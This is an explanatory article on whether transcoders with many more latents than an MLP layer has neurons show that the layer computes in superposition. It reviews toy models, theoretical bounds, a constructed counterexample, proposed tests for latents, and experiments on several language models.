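# Transcoders wider than the MLP layer as evidence of computation in superposition

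## MLP layers, superposition and transcoders

A transcoder is a neural network trained to stand in for one multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer of a language model. It has a single hidden layer, usually much wider than the MLP layer it imitates, but only tens of its units are active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). Transcoders are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms a trained network runs. Many neurons in an MLP layer are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, and a transcoder's units are often easier to label.

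Transcoders often have ten or more times as many units as the MLP layer has neurons. Some researchers take this as a sign that the layer itself computes more functions than it has neurons, but others disagree. Following the disagreement requires knowing fairly precisely what an MLP layer does and what a transcoder copies.

### The MLP layer and its neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Every layer reads this vector and adds its own output to it, so the vector is a running sum, known as the residual stream. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, it has 2,560 entries. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP layers work on each token's vector separately, and in their simplest form they turn an input x into an output y like this:

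y = W_out σ(W_in x)

Each neuron has one row of W_in and one column of W_out. It takes the dot product of its row with x, applies the nonlinear function σ, and multiplies its column by the result. The layer's output is the sum of these scaled columns. A common σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and many models add a constant (a bias) before σ. So each neuron depends on the input along one direction and changes the output along one direction. Since σ is the only nonlinear part of the layer, the layer has exactly as many nonlinear steps as neurons.

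Gemma, Llama and Qwen use a gated version. Noam Shazeer brought several such designs into the transformer in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) one of them, SwiGLU, spread to the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families. A gated neuron has two input directions, W_gate and W_up. It computes g = W_gate · x and u = W_up · x, and its activation is

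a = σ(g) · u

which then scales its output column, W_down. When g is large and positive, σ(g) is close to g, and the activation is roughly the product g · u. This product is large and positive when both factors are, that is, when x lies far along W_up + W_gate. It is large and negative when g is positive and u negative, and then the line that matters is W_up − W_gate. For this reason Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each gated neuron as two units, one per sign of the activation, with two nearly orthogonal input directions and opposite output directions. The 10,240 neurons in a Gemma 3 4B layer become 20,480 on this count.

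### Storing features and computing them

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents or computes, such as "this text is in French". If features correspond to directions in the residual stream, a space of 2,560 dimensions can hold more than 2,560 of them, provided that few are active at once. This is called representational superposition.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case in which a single number stores two features. Each feature, f₁ and f₂, is either 0 or 1, and the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except when both features are on, because h is then zero. If each feature is on for 1% of tokens, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 tokens, and the readout explains about 99% of the variance of each feature, while no linear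 readout explains more than half. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks learn such arrangements through ordinary training. A network with two dimensions for five features stored only the two most important when the features were always active, but stored all five, at overlapping angles, when they were sparse.

In these examples, the features exist before they are compressed, and the readout only recovers them. Computation in superposition is the stronger claim that the layer computes more nonlinear functions of its input than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among them.

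Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to compute absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a dedicated circuit needs two neurons per feature, and a network with six neurons and three features learned that circuit. They then trained a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 dedicated circuits. Once the features were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons, and individual neurons contributed to several features each.

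One pattern they traced shows how two features can share a neuron. The neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and writes to their outputs with weights ½ and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but a spurious 4 to B's. When B is −1, the activation is ½, which adds the correct 1 to B's output and only ¼ of interference to A's. A second neuron lowers B's output whenever A would have raised it, and a final ReLU clips negative values to zero. The result is approximate and goes wrong when A and B are active together, which is rare when features are sparse.

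Logical ANDs are the other standard example. If x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 only when both are on, so one neuron can compute one AND. A hundred inputs have 4,950 pairs, so computing every AND this way takes 4,950 neurons. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, so that it fires when at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs of a pair gives the AND of that pair. Other active inputs add noise, but if few are on at a time, the average stays close to the right answer with far fewer neurons than pairs. Nonlinear activations are the scarce resource in this task, as *Compressed Computation* (2025) makes explicit.

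Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from their toy results that real models are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". If so, a wide, sparse replacement for an MLP layer seems a natural way to look for the larger network.

### Transcoders, sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders

Others had suggested the idea earlier, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, were the ones who developed it in detail. Their transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x and predicts its output y:

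z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

y ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per latent, the usual name for a unit of such a dictionary. Each latent has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc), which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion. In form, then, a transcoder is itself a ReLU MLP layer. What sets it apart is its width and the loss that it minimises in training:

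‖MLP(x) − (W_dec z + b_dec)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared prediction error. The right-hand term is the sum of the latents' activations, a penalty that pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty also tends to shrink the active latents below the values they should have. Two later designs avoid this shrinkage. A TopK transcoder drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each token. A JumpReLU transcoder penalises the number of active latents directly and gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent is zero and above which its value passes unchanged.

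A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has the same architecture as a transcoder, but it is trained to reconstruct its own input. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an SAE might split the model's activations for the word "me" in "Sally threw the ball to me" into a direction for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for sports. These directions describe what the model represents at one point, so an SAE on the MLP's output can show what the output contains but not how the layer computed it from x. A transcoder latent pairs a condition on the input with an effect on the output, so it models a step of computation.

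Dunefsky and colleagues value this pairing because it makes connections between layers easy to calculate. The direct contribution of an early latent to a later one is the early latent's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of its decoder vector with the later latent's encoder vector. But as Shi and colleagues point out, that number is a property of the replacement, and it describes the model only as far as the replacement approximates the layer. The loss measures how closely their outputs match, not whether they compute those outputs in the same way.

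In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later MLP. A CLT can therefore use one latent for a feature that persists through ten layers, which may appear ten times in ordinary per-layer dictionaries. This makes it harder to compare the number of latents with the number of neurons, because the latents that read at layer 12, for example, do not replace the layer-12 MLP by themselves. One cannot simply divide their number by the number of neurons in that layer.

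### Measuring a replacement

L0 is the average number of latents active per token. If three tokens activate 40, 60 and 80 latents, L0 is 60.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the MLP output. An error of 50 against a variance of 200 gives an FVU of 0.25. Always predicting the average output gives an FVU of 1, and a replacement that predicts worse than that has an FVU above 1.

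Replacement KL measures the transcoder's effect on the model's next-token predictions. One replaces the MLP layer with the transcoder, runs the rest of the model, and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and altered probability distributions. If the original model gives two candidate tokens 80% and 20%, and the altered model gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.09 nats. Dunefsky and colleagues used a closely related measure, the increase in the model's prediction loss. FVU and replacement KL can differ because FVU weights each direction of the output by its variance, whether or not later layers use it, while KL reflects only what affects the prediction.

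The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of a layer's output with respect to its input at a given token. For the AND neuron above, it is the row (1, 1) when both inputs are on, since a small change in either moves the output by the same amount, and (0, 0) when both are off. The Jacobian can distinguish replacements that the other measures cannot. Suppose a layer computes x₁ + x₂ and its replacement computes 2x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are equal on every token, the outputs agree perfectly, so FVU and replacement KL are both zero. But the Jacobians are (1, 1) and (2, 0), and their cosine similarity is only 0.71. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this similarity Jacobian alignment and use it to assess mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether a replacement reaches its outputs in the same way as the original layer. The test is local because it compares responses to very small changes in the input, so a large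 intervention could still expose a difference.

### Two ratios, and what the width is a count of

A transcoder can be wide compared with the residual stream or with the MLP layer. Dunefsky and colleagues compare it with the residual stream, and note that the number of latents is usually far greater than the stream's dimension. But the MLP layer is also wider than the residual stream, by a factor of four in Gemma 3 4B, or eight if each gated neuron is counted once per sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several widths on one layer of this model. The ratios for three of those widths are as follows.

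| Latents | Per residual dimension | Per neuron | Per neuron and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 12.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 262,144 | 102.4 | 25.6 | 12.8 |
| 1,048,576 | 409.6 | 102.4 | 51.2 |

The narrowest of these transcoders has almost 13 latents per residual dimension but fewer than two per signed neuron. We would expect more latents than residual dimensions from representational superposition alone, so only the ratio of latents to neurons bears on computation in superposition.

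The width is chosen before training, and some latents never activate. The relevant count is therefore the number of live latents, those active on at least some tokens of the evaluation text. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live. They also cite a warning published with Gemma Scope, a large open collection of SAEs, that many latents probably overlap and that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features.

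### The inference and its four readings

A sparse replacement for an MLP layer can use many more live latents than the layer has neurons to reproduce the layer's output. It is contested whether this shows that the layer computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. For example, a ReLU layer might have 1,000 neurons and a good transcoder for it might have 10,000 live latents. The extra latents can be interpreted in at least four ways, and a single transcoder may contain some latents of each kind.

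The inference is right if the latents are computed features. In that case, the layer evaluates something like 10,000 different nonlinear functions, as in the absolute-value network, and the transcoder gives each function its own unit.

The transcoder's extra latents may instead come from feature splitting. The layer might have one detector for dates, for example, which the transcoder splits into a dozen latents for dates in news reports, dates in citations and so on. A wider transcoder would split the same function even further.

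The surplus could also consist of artifacts of dictionary training. Sparsity pressure can produce a latent for "red square" even if the layer treats colour and shape independently, because that latent represents a red square with one active unit, while separate latents for "red" and "square" would need two. The choice of error term also matters. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A second dictionary, whose training also took account of the model's predictions, used two latents for the same neighbourhood.

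The last interpretation is that the latents stand for directions that the MLP output represents but the layer did not compute. Two ReLU neurons can copy a number, since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u, so 1,000 neurons can pass 500 numbers through unchanged. Those 500 numbers may hold thousands of sparse features that earlier layers computed and stored in superposition. A sparse transcoder would need a latent for each of these features, even though the layer computed none of them. Elhage and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a small ReLU network only to reproduce its input. When the hidden neurons had biases, training made the biases positive, which moved the neurons into the range where ReLU is linear.

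## What theory allows, and what width alone can prove

If a transcoder's extra latents are features that the MLP layer computes, the layer must be able to compute more functions than it has neurons. Theorists have proved that this is possible for logical ANDs of sparse inputs, and have found limits on it. But a transcoder can have far more latents than the layer has neurons and reproduce the layer's output exactly even when the layer computes nothing, as an example with four neurons shows.

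### Sharing neurons among ANDs

Hänni and colleagues count a function as computed if some fixed weighted sum of the neurons' activations gives its value to within a small error on every allowed input. Their inputs are m numbers, each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, and each input joins a given neuron's subset with probability p. The neuron adds up its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU:

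a = ReLU(number of active inputs in the subset − 1)

So a is 0 when at most one input in the subset is active, 1 when two are, and 2 when three are. To read off the AND of two inputs, one averages the activations of all neurons that read both.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 10,240 neurons, and each neuron is connected to each input with probability p = 5%. Each neuron then reads about 50 inputs, which form 1,225 pairs. Each input reaches about 512 neurons, and any two inputs share about 26 neurons (10,240 × 0.05²). The 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs, so a layer that computes the AND of every pair provides about 49 ANDs per neuron.

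The readout is not exact because the 26 neurons also read other inputs. Suppose five inputs are on. If both members of the pair are among them, every one of the 26 neurons has an activation of at least 1, and each of the three other active inputs adds 1 in about 5% of the neurons. The average is therefore about 1.15 instead of 1. If only one member of the pair is on, it cancels the −1, and the neuron's activation is the number of other active inputs that it happens to read. There are four of these, so the average is 0.2 instead of 0. If neither member is on, a neuron needs two of the five active inputs in its subset to fire at all, which is rare. With 20 active inputs, the same calculation gives much larger errors:

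| Members of the pair that are on | Correct value | Average readout, 5 inputs active | Average readout, 20 inputs active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.15 | 1.90 |
| One | 0 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Individual pairs scatter around these averages, but with five active inputs, a threshold near 0.6 still separates true ANDs from false ones for nearly all pairs. With 20 active inputs, a false AND gives a readout of 0.95, about the same as a true AND when few other inputs are active, so no fixed threshold works in both cases.

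The largest error, about p for each additional active input, comes from the case with one member on. Lowering p reduces it, but p cannot fall much below 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons, because two inputs would then have no neurons in common. The error therefore shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many neurons. The number of inputs, m, hardly matters. Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed error and a fixed number of active inputs, the number of neurons only has to grow as a power of log m. Their result describes very large layers. In their proof, p is (log m)²/√n, which would be 0.47 in the example above, so each neuron would read almost half of the inputs.

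Weighted sums of n activations and a constant can produce at most n + 1 linearly independent functions. The 499,500 ANDs are linearly independent, so reading them all off exactly would take almost as many neurons as there are ANDs. A layer that computes them in superposition has far fewer neurons, so it can only approximate them, with small errors.

*Circuits in Superposition* extends the framework for computation in superposition from Boolean gates to many small networks packed into a larger one. Toy networks can also learn to share neurons through training, without hand-built weights, as *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues for a network with 100 features.

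### Upper and lower bounds

In the example, every input has its own coordinate. But an MLP layer in a transformer reads a residual stream that may already store its features in superposition, so each feature arrives with a little of the others mixed in. In a space of D dimensions, this cross-talk is about 1/√D per active feature. A neuron that reads mp features picks up mp of these errors, and because their signs are random, they add up to about √(mp/D). If D equals n and p is close to 1/√n, the total stays small as long as m is well below n^1.5.

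Hänni and colleagues reach this capacity for general circuits. A network with n neurons per layer can emulate a sparse Boolean circuit about n^1.5 wide, so M functions per layer take about M^(2/3) neurons. They follow each computing layer with an error-correcting layer that rounds values to whole numbers, because small errors would otherwise grow with depth. For computing all pairwise ANDs of m superposed inputs, their abstract also gives m^(2/3) neurons, but a theorem in the body of the paper gives √m.

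Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, do better for an arbitrary list of M ANDs. In their main technique, each AND has its own random code, a set of neurons to which the network routes the AND's two inputs. The neurons subtract 1 and apply a ReLU, as before. The network then averages over the set to dilute the noise from overlapping sets, and another ReLU removes what is left. This works when each input takes part in few ANDs (at most M^(1/4)). For inputs that take part in many, they assign the codes to the inputs instead, as Hänni and colleagues do. The construction takes about √M · log M neurons per layer and a small, fixed number of layers, and it makes no errors if at most two inputs are active at once.

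They also prove a lower bound by counting. If an architecture can compute any of K different functions depending on its weights, the weights must hold at least log₂ K bits. When the outputs come in a fixed order, there are M! ways to assign M ANDs to them, each giving a different function. The weights must therefore hold at least log₂(M!) bits, or roughly M log M. If there are only a few layers, each with n × n weights of a few bits each, n must be at least of the order of √(M log M), so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. The bound still holds, up to a constant, if the network is wrong on some fixed share of inputs below one half. Storing M features without computing anything takes far fewer neurons, since about log M can be enough.

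The random-subset layer computes about m²/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. This doesn't break the bound, because the layer's inputs and outputs are not in superposition. Its readout has a separate set of weights for every AND, which adds up to far more than n² weights. *Compressed Computation* makes the related point that the readout effectively gives the model two layers. An MLP layer in a transformer has no such readout of its own and has to fit its results into the residual stream, so it should be compared with the figures for superposed inputs and outputs.

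Hänni and colleagues mention a limit of about d² features for d dimensions in a remark, but prove only constructions. Adler and Shavit's bound applies to architectures that must be able to compute every task in a family. A trained language model computes one particular function, which may need much less than the bound. Adler and Shavit acknowledge this objection and suggest that one could extend the bound to language models by showing that differently shuffled training texts lead to sufficiently different models, but they do not attempt a proof.

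### A layer with 10,240 neurons and 262,144 latents

The Gemma 3 4B layer from the previous section has 10,240 neurons, and one of its transcoders has 262,144 latents. The table below estimates how many neurons the layer would need if every latent were a separate function. The estimates use base-2 logarithms and set all unknown constants to 1. The row for Hänni and colleagues also leaves out powers of log M.

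| | Formula | M = 262,144 | M = 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per function | M | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |
| Hänni and colleagues, construction | M^(2/3) | 4,096 | 10,321 |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | √M · log M | 9,216 | 20,480 |
| Adler and Shavit, lower bound | √(M log M) | 2,172 | 4,579 |

On these figures, 262,144 functions are possible in principle. Another transcoder for the same layer is about a million features wide. Computing that many functions with 10,240 neurons is at or beyond what the constructions can do, but the lower bound does not rule it out. Counting weights gives a similar answer. Specifying the order of 262,144 outputs takes about 4.3 million bits, and the layer's three weight matrices contain 78.6 million numbers.

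The formulas assume that the residual stream is as wide as the layer, but it has only 2,560 dimensions. With D = 2,560 and n = 10,240, the cross-talk estimate above limits the number of features to about D√n, or 259,000. The estimate ignores constants and logarithms, so its closeness to 262,144 is a coincidence, but it suggests that the layer has room for far fewer features than the table implies.

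The number of active features matters even more. The width Hänni and colleagues need for general circuits includes a factor of s², where s is the largest number of features active at once. For s = 50 this factor is 2,500, and 262,144 functions would need about ten million neurons. Adler and Shavit's construction has a factor that more than doubles with every additional active input. Transcoders typically have tens of latents active per token, and with that many active, neither construction guarantees anything for a layer of this size, although a real layer might manage with weaker guarantees.

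*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions the stored vector itself needs. In its model, the vector is a sum of k random directions, one for each active feature out of m, and a separate threshold unit reads each pairwise AND. The answer depends on whether the expected number of wrong outputs must go to zero, or all outputs must only be right with high probability. The first requirement can take more dimensions, because the ANDs read the same noisy features and a rare bad draw makes many of them wrong at once. Choosing the units' thresholds well reduces the number of dimensions needed. For 10 active features out of 262,144, the formulas give between about 1,300 and 2,400 dimensions, depending on the requirement and the thresholds. For 50 active features, they give between about 9,000 and 13,000, several times the width of Gemma's residual stream.

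These thresholds are for computing all 34 billion pairwise ANDs correctly, which no language model needs to do. A layer that computed only a small selection of them, with some mistakes, could fall below the thresholds. But across all 34 billion, even an error rate of one in a billion would leave about 34 wrong outputs on every input, so a tiny average error does not mean that every function is computed correctly.

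The theory leaves open whether a layer like this one could compute 262,144 functions. To find out whether it does, we would have to examine the latents.

### An exact, wide transcoder for a layer that computes nothing

Consider an MLP layer with four ReLU neurons that reads a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane. Two neurons handle each coordinate:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁

y₂ = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) = x₂

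The layer copies its input to its output. Suppose the input is always one of m vectors of length 1, u₁ to u_m, spaced 360/m degrees apart around a circle. With m = 12, the vectors could stand for the months of the year.

Now build a transcoder with m latents. Latent j has u_j as its encoder vector and subtracts a threshold θ = cos(360°/m):

z_j = ReLU(u_j · x − θ)

When the input is u_k, the dot product u_j · u_k is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 for latent k, θ for its two neighbours, and less than θ for the others. So only latent k is active, and its value is 1 − θ. If each latent's decoder vector is u_j/(1 − θ), the transcoder outputs u_k, as the layer does.

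For m = 12, the threshold is cos 30° = 0.866, the active latent has the value 0.134, and the decoder scale is 1/0.134, or about 7.5. L0 is 1, and the prediction error is zero, so the FVU and the replacement KL are zero too. There are three latents per neuron, and each responds to exactly one month, so they would be easy to label. The number of latents per neuron can be made arbitrarily large with the error still at zero; with 360 directions, it would be 90.

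Yet the layer computes nothing. Any weighted sum of its output is the same weighted sum of its input, so nothing is easier to read from the output than from the input. The twelve directions were already in the input. The transcoder's own ReLUs pick out a single month, and the layer has no step that does this.

Training could still produce this solution. A transcoder that copies the four neurons also has zero error, so the comparison depends on the sparsity penalty. When the latents are scaled so that every decoder vector has length 1, which makes the penalties comparable, the activations of the four copied neurons add up to 1.24 on average over the twelve inputs, and those of the twelve month latents add up to 1. The usual training loss is therefore lower for the twelve latents, although the four describe the layer correctly.

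The trick also works when the layer is nonlinear. For any layer and any list of N different inputs of length 1, a transcoder with N latents can act as a lookup table, reproducing the layer's output on those inputs exactly with one latent active at a time. Each latent's encoder vector is one of the inputs, its threshold is the largest dot product between that input and any other in the list, and its decoder vector is a multiple of the layer's output on that input.

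Real transcoders are not lookup tables of this sort, because researchers test them on many more tokens than they have latents. Their low error shows that a limited set of sparse patterns describes the layer's inputs and outputs well. But the twelve months are also such a set, and they come from the input, so low error doesn't show that the patterns come from the layer's computation.

### What follows from having more latents than dimensions

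If there are more latents than output dimensions, their decoder vectors cannot all be perpendicular. So if the latents are real features of the output, the output stores features in superposition. This holds in the example, where twelve months share two dimensions and neighbouring directions have a cosine similarity of 0.87.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give the minimum overlap. For F directions of length 1 in d dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between different directions is at least

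√((F − d) / (d(F − 1)))

The lowest possible typical overlap between 262,144 directions in 2,560 dimensions is 0.0197, so a readout along one direction picks up about 2% of any other active feature. Random directions in 2,560 dimensions have a typical overlap of 0.0198, which is almost the same. Borobia and colleagues measured the squared cross-talk of random codes with the best linear readout and found it within 0.05% of the minimum in all seven cases they tried. For 40 released matrices (24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP output matrices), it was between 0.6% and 20% above the minimum. The fact that decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular is therefore not evidence that training arranged them, or that the layer computes anything along them.

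A large number of memorised facts also doesn't imply that neurons compute in superposition. *Computation in Superposition* describes a hand-built network that memorises any number of name pairs with two neurons, using an encoding that avoids superposition. A simple encoding shows how this can work. Suppose the first name of athlete number k adds k to some coordinate t, and the last name subtracts k. Then ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t) is zero exactly when the two names belong to the same athlete, however many athletes there are. The two neurons together compute one function, the distance between two numbers. If a dictionary had a latent for every athlete, its width would reflect the number of athletes, not the number of functions the neurons compute.

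The inference from width is valid if each of the 262,144 latents stands for a different nonlinear function that the layer itself computes. With only 10,240 neurons, the layer could not give each function its own neuron, so some functions would have to share. The hard part is showing that the latents meet this condition.

### Five tests for a latent

A latent should pass five tests before it counts as a function computed in superposition. The claim about the whole layer is that more latents pass than the layer has neurons. If each sign is counted separately in a gated layer, the passing latents must outnumber its 20,480 signed units.

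1. The layer forms the feature nonlinearly. A latent fails if a linear map from the layer's input reproduces its contribution to the output, as happens with all twelve months. It is not enough that the latent itself has a ReLU. Shi and colleagues emphasise that which features one can recover from a vector depends on the decoder, and a nonlinear decoder can extract a feature that was there all along.

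2. The latent recurs in other training runs and at other widths. If the inputs in the example filled the whole circle, and not just twelve points, a dictionary could start its directions at any angle. Two runs would then probably produce different latents, and a dictionary of twice the width would cut the circle into finer pieces. Such latents depend on the dictionary as much as on the layer. Recurrence is weak evidence by itself, however, because with twelve fixed inputs every successful run might find the same twelve months.

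3. The latent responds to changed inputs as the layer does. This is where the month latents fail most clearly. If one shrinks an input to 80% of its length, the layer's output shrinks to 80% as well, but the dot product falls to 0.8, below the threshold, and the transcoder's output is zero. If one doubles the input, the layer's output has length 2 and the transcoder's has length 20.7, because four other latents switch on. For an input halfway between two months, the transcoder's output points in the right direction but is 44% too long. None of this shows up in the error on the original twelve inputs. Small changes are enough to detect it: if one raises the threshold slightly, so that the neighbours stay firmly off, the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder is 0.71.

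4. The neurons that carry the function also carry others. If a latent has the same input and output directions as one neuron, it is that neuron under another name, and it adds nothing to the number of functions. In the random-subset layer, about 26 neurons carry each AND and each neuron serves 1,225 pairs. Hänni and colleagues expect something similar in real networks that rely heavily on superposition, with few sparse features confined to one or a few neurons. But shared neurons do not prove superposition either. If a layer has as many features as neurons, and their directions are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons, every neuron responds to several features, as Shi and colleagues point out. So this test only means something alongside a count of the functions.

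5. Later layers use the feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, which nobody has trained on anything, already allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND of its sparse inputs. The readout gives a neuron a positive weight if its input weights for the two features have the same sign, and a negative one if they differ. If at least one of the features is off, the positive and negative parts cancel on average. If both are on, neurons with matching signs receive a larger combined push in one direction or the other, and since the ReLU keeps only the positive side, their activations are larger on average. Nothing in the network need ever read these ANDs. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this could explain a finding by Marks, who could read arbitrary XORs of concepts from the activations of language models. They also conclude that some of the features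 that sparse autoencoders find may play no part in the model's computation. To show use, one has to remove or change the latent's contribution in the original model and measure what happens to its predictions. In the survey by Shi and colleagues, which grades claims about features on six levels, the claims near the top of the scale also require such an intervention.

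## Wide transcoders on language models

Researchers have trained sparse dictionaries with many more latents than neurons on models ranging from a one-layer transformer to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and most of the latents they inspected were easy to label. How strongly this supports computation in superposition depends on how wide the dictionaries are, how much of the layer's computation they fail to capture, and what else could produce such latents.

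### From neuron activations to transcoders

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. Each SAE reconstructed the 512 neuron activations on a token as a sum of a few latents. The paper focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents, eight per neuron, many of which responded to something recognisable, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. So the activations held more sparse directions than there were neurons, which is representational superposition. But a token's embedding already indicates its script, so a latent for Arabic script may represent information the MLP received rather than computed.

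Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on GPT-2 small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Each transcoder had 32 latents per residual dimension, or 24,576, 32,768 and 65,536 latents respectively. The MLP layers of these models have four neurons per residual dimension, so the transcoders again had eight latents per neuron.

For comparison, they trained SAEs of the same widths on the MLP output, then measured the model's prediction loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text with each dictionary's output substituted for the MLP's. They compared this with the loss of the untouched model and of a model whose MLP output was fixed at its average, because a layer that matters little is easy to replace. At a given L0, the transcoders matched or beat the SAEs, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. However, they had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, and they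 acknowledge that better settings might have put the SAEs ahead.

They also drew 50 random latents from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE with a similar L0 (44 and 48) and almost the same prediction loss (3.35 and 3.36 nats). A human rater went through the 100 latents in shuffled order, looking at the texts that activated each one most strongly without knowing which dictionary it came from.

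| | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Not interpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples of 50, these differences could easily be due to chance. The SAE and the transcoder differed more in how many of their interpretable latents seemed to fire on a particular token regardless of context, with 16 for the SAE and 6 for the transcoder.

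The SAE in this test is a useful control because it encoded the MLP layer's input, so none of its latents can represent something the layer computed. Even so, 38 of the 50 were interpretable. We would therefore expect a high share of a transcoder's latents to be interpretable even if they only picked out features already in the residual stream.

### Automated interpretability scores

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) replaced the human rater with a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. The model read 40 excerpts that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of the latent. They then tested the explanation on 50 other activating excerpts and 50 non-activating ones. In the detection test, the model judged whether an excerpt activated the latent. In the fuzzing test, it judged whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated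 the latent. Random guessing scores 50% on both tests. In the simulation test, the model predicted how strongly the latent fired on each token.

The results below are for dictionaries on Pythia-160M. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, about 11 per neuron, and 32 of them were active per token. The skip transcoder is a transcoder with an extra linear path from the layer's input to its output.

| | SAE on the MLP output | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
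|---|---|---|---|
| Detection accuracy | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Fuzzing accuracy | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Simulation score | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Increase in prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The plain transcoder's latents were clearly easier to explain than the SAE's, but the transcoder raised the model's loss slightly more. With 64 active latents per token, the SAE's loss increase fell to 0.79% while the transcoder's rose to 1.46%. More active latents should reduce the error, so part of this gap probably comes from differences between training runs. On Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, Paulo and colleagues compared only SAEs and skip transcoders, with about 14 to 16 latents per neuron. The skip transcoders scored 4 to 11 points higher on detection and fuzzing and raised the loss less in every case.

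The SAEs here read the MLP layer's output, while the transcoders read its input. This difference could explain some of the transcoders' advantage if the input is easier to divide into recognisable conditions than the output. The human ratings from Dunefsky and colleagues fit this explanation, since the gap nearly disappeared when both dictionaries read the input. But that comparison was small and used a different model.

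These tests also score one latent at a time and never check whether two explanations overlap, so they would not reveal feature splitting. Paulo and colleagues did test for a related problem, feature absorption. For example, a latent for words that start with L might stay silent on "lion" because a separate "lion" latent is active and using both would add another active latent. They found absorption about as often in transcoders as in SAEs, though the measurements were noisy. A "lion" latent that forms this way would be easy to label even though it results from sparsity pressure.

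### Replacing every MLP layer at once

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The transcoders had between 300,000 and 10 million latents for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Haiku. These are totals over all layers, and for cross-layer transcoders they give no simple ratio of latents to neurons.

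The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had an L0 of 88 and an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. As the dictionaries grew, the error fell and automated interpretability scores rose. But Ameisen and colleagues also trained the larger dictionaries for more steps, so width is not the only possible cause.

They then ran the 18-layer model with the cross-layer transcoder in place of all its MLP layers. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, limited to those on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. Excluding confident predictions made the test harder, and excluding wrong ones may have made it easier, so 50% is not an estimate for ordinary text. Per-layer transcoders did worse, as did the model's own neurons with weak activations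 set to zero. Replacing a single layer usually raises the loss by only about a percent, but when every layer is replaced, each one receives the errors of those before it.

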